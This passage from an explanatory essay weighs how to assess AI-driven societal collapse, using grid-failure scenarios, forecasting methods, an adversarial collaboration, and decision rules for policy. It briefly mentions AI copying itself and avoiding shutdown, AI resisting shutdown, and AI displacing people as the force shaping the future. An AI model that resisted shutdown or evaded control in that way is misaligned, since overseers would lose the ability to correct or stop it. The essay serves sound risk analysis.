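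Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is the closest real case to the last two steps. The hurricane destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and researchers estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual died over the next six months. Yet government and trade continued. Many homes regained power long before the last ones did, and the mainland United States sent crews, money and supplies. Twelve countries would need far more help than one island, but a software fault might leave the power lines intact, which would make repairs much quicker.

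The blackout in Spain and Portugal had nothing to do with AI. Engineers restarted the Spanish grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, so a failure that also stopped the neighbouring grids would remove one of the barriers that worked in this blackout. It would therefore be especially useful to find out whether each grid could restart alone, and engineers can investigate that now.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of barriers matters less than what they depend on, because barriers that need the same phone network can fail together, just as services that share an AI model can.

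The paper is conceptual. It gives no scores for the barriers and estimates no probability of collapse or extinction. It does include an equation for combining such estimates if anyone had them:

chance of a permanent outcome = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it has a permanent outcome) + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe.

The last term covers cases such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. The equation is true by definition, but using it can prevent a mistake. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and ten of those catastrophes are permanent. A new rule prevents 80 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the permanent ones. Eight of the remaining 18 are permanent, so the permanent share has risen from 10 to 44 per cent. Someone who looked only at that share would think the rule had made the world more dangerous, although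 the chance of a permanent catastrophe has fallen from 1 to 0.8 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring smaller things first: how often people notice a particular dangerous behaviour while they can still do something about it, how often they then stop it, and how often services recover from a particular disruption. A good recovery rate in local incidents would not carry over to a worldwide failure, because many of the helpers would be in trouble too.

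### From a story to questions with answers

A forecasting question needs an event, a threshold, a date and a source that will settle it. Without them, a question such as "Will AI make electricity less reliable?" is hard to score, because people could argue about the answer for years. From the grid scenario, a forecaster could ask whether at least three European countries will have the same AI model controlling their national grids by 31 December 2028, according to the operators' annual reports. A forecaster could also ask whether, before 2030, a power cut that an official inquiry blames on AI will leave a million homes without electricity for a week. CitriniResearch's figure for American job openings was easy to check because it was similarly specific.

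Forecasting questions are more useful for policy when they include conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of whether large language models (LLMs) could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that risk would change if models reached certain abilities or developers added certain safeguards. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models met certain performance tests. Conditional questions also help when a warning might lead people to prevent what it predicts, since forecasters can say what they expect with and without that response.

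A poor threshold can make an answer almost meaningless. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study from June 2026, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and people would struggle to agree on when an intangible impact had happened. The result is a reason to take these risks seriously, but we can learn little from it about societal collapse.

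A test is also more useful the more its result would change people's minds. Suppose you put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that crews will fail a drill next year. A failure would raise your estimate to 30 per cent and a pass would lower it to 5, so the drill is well worth watching. You would learn very little from a drill that would leave you at either 10.5 or 9.5 per cent.

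### An argument between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for useful questions in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and two were experts in the subject. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

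The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

| Median estimate | Sceptical | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
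| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Both groups expected very capable AI, but they disagreed mostly about how soon it would far surpass people, whether its goals would endanger them and how well society would respond. "Severe harm" in the fourth row also includes very low well-being and large falls in population, which partly explains why the two groups' estimates were so much closer there.

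One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the organisers expected one of the top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not strong tests of this disagreement.

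The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. Most collapse scenarios are arguments of this kind, so the two groups could understand a scenario equally well and still disagree about how much weight it deserves. There were only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the medians do not represent experts in general.

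Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of responses from scholars who had taken part in one described a change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent described it as complicated.

The institute has since begun to check forecasts against events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so their short-term record gives little reason to trust one group's estimates for 2100 over the other's.

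The institute also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 about a mechanism common to many scenarios, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A later survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity, from any cause and from AI directly. Participants also predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Even specialists can word a question badly. The institute revised an early report from the panel because it had framed a question incorrectly, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

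### Saying how much is unknown

A single probability can hide how little evidence lies behind it. Andrew Lohn (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate from these that the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but it could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, because the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility.

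Two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent may be relying on very different amounts of evidence. The first may have strong evidence, with one part pointing to a catastrophe for every three parts against. The second may assign 0.1 per cent to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.3 per cent to evidence against it and 99.6 per cent to ignorance, which gives the same odds of one to three. More research would probably change the second expert's estimate much more than the first's. Lohn therefore wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is.

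These figures are still personal judgements, because nobody knows how many outcomes are possible. They are also not enough to choose a policy when most of the answer is "we do not know".

### Three ways to decide

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, is a method for finding policies that do acceptably in many futures. Planners usually test a policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and find what its failures have in common. They then change the policy and test it again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for drought. It works less well for AI because the simulations would need believable rules for how AI fails and how people respond, and nobody has yet tested such rules on anything like a societal collapse.

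One precautionary rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would forbid almost any action if it were applied to everything, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited it in his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, building on conditions from John Rawls. The rule applies when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains beyond what the cautious policy guarantees, and when the other policies could have unacceptable results. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. Hansson's test for an equally plausible opposite effect could help decide whether a scenario is realistic.

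Stress testing does not need a probability either. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks against a deeper recession than most economists expected, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. But the scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent that year, and the actual figure was 9.3 per cent. A system can therefore pass a stress test because the test was too mild.

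These rules can disagree. Suppose a government has to choose whether to let AI run its grid, and expects a large city to lose electricity for this many days in each of three possible futures:

| | Severe storms | Cyberattack | Faulty AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Let AI run the grid | 3 | 6 | 90 |

The government regards up to ten days as acceptable. If it uses a simple version of robust decision-making that counts acceptable results, it lets AI run the grid, because AI's results are acceptable in two futures and the older system's in only one. If it follows the precautionary rule, it keeps AI out, because 14 days is much better than 90. If it requires every policy to pass a stress test for all three shocks, it rejects both.

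Each answer depends on a choice that someone could dispute. Adding more storm futures to the table would make AI look better without making storms more likely. A more careful robust analysis might compare each policy with the best one in each future. Keeping AI out would then mean at most nine extra days without power, while using AI could mean 88, so the analysis would favour keeping AI out. The precautionary choice depends on whether a 90-day failure is realistic. Someone who thinks engineers would restore power within a week, as they did in Spain, would reject that column.

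The government may also need only a rough estimate of the probability. If storms and a cyberattack are equally likely, AI gives fewer expected days without power as long as the chance of the faulty model is below about 9 per cent. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 1 or 3 per cent would still recommend the same policy if only the average matters. The government could still prefer caution if a 90-day blackout would do much more than nine times the harm of a ten-day one.

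Better still, it could look for a third policy. For example, AI could run the grid in normal times while crews practise running it by hand every month and the government keeps a second control system that does not use the model. The three figures might then become 4, 7 and 9 days. All three rules would favour this policy over the other two, and the remaining question would be whether it is worth the money.

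### Do these scenarios distract from present harms?

Like Nordmann, some critics of AI scenarios think stories about distant disasters draw attention and money away from the harm AI does today. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers dealt with infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The critics they cite would rather see work on problems such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups, or society's dependence on privately owned systems.

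Bareis and colleagues give good evidence that these scenarios reach politicians. For example, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. A California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. The evidence that such scenarios displace other laws is weaker and consists mainly of critics' arguments. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024 but signed more than a dozen other AI bills the same month, including several against deepfakes. California might have passed more such laws if nobody had talked about catastrophe, but the scenarios clearly did not stop it from dealing with present harms.

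The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in 2025, in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle the matter for governments and research funders, because money they spend on preventing catastrophes can't also be spent on immediate harms.

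Some measures help with both present and future harms. In the Netherlands, tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Trained staff with the power to overrule such a system could correct its mistakes today and keep payments going if it failed. Backup capacity similarly helps in ordinary storms and cyberattacks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 experts assessed discrimination and loss of privacy in the same study as weapons and cyberattacks, so researchers can study present and future harms together.

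Other measures serve only one purpose. Compensating the Dutch parents would do little to prevent a collapse, and research into whether a future AI might resist shutdown would not help them much. Governments still have to divide their money between such measures. Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is built into society now. Someone using Sienicki and Sienicki's method would study many of the same arrangements to find the barriers.

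### Proof that would come too late

Asking for evidence before acting on a scenario is reasonable, but some evidence could come only from the disaster itself. For example, nobody can test whether a society would recover from a worldwide AI failure. A government that waited for proof of the last step in a collapse scenario would therefore act too late.

A scenario whose probability is unknown can still be tested by looking for evidence of its earlier steps. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were mostly unpersuaded by theory, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The worried group would have been less worried if years of progress had passed without such abilities appearing. Both standards are fair because evidence could meet them before a catastrophe. Someone who treated every year without dangerous abilities as a sign of hidden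 danger would be as hard to correct as someone who wanted to see a collapse first.

How long a government can wait also depends on how long a precaution takes. If training enough grid operators takes four years and clear warning signs would appear only two years before a failure, a government that waits for the signs will finish the training two years too late. Monthly practice costs little to begin early and is easy to stop if it proves unnecessary. A permanent ban on AI in electricity grids would need stronger evidence, because it would give up AI's benefits during storms and cyberattacks.

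A government could decide in advance how to act on the results of the yearly drill. It might hand no more of the grid over to AI if fewer than nine in ten crews can restart their section by hand. It could also set a date for ending the drills if the grid comes to use several unrelated models, any of which can take over from another within an hour.
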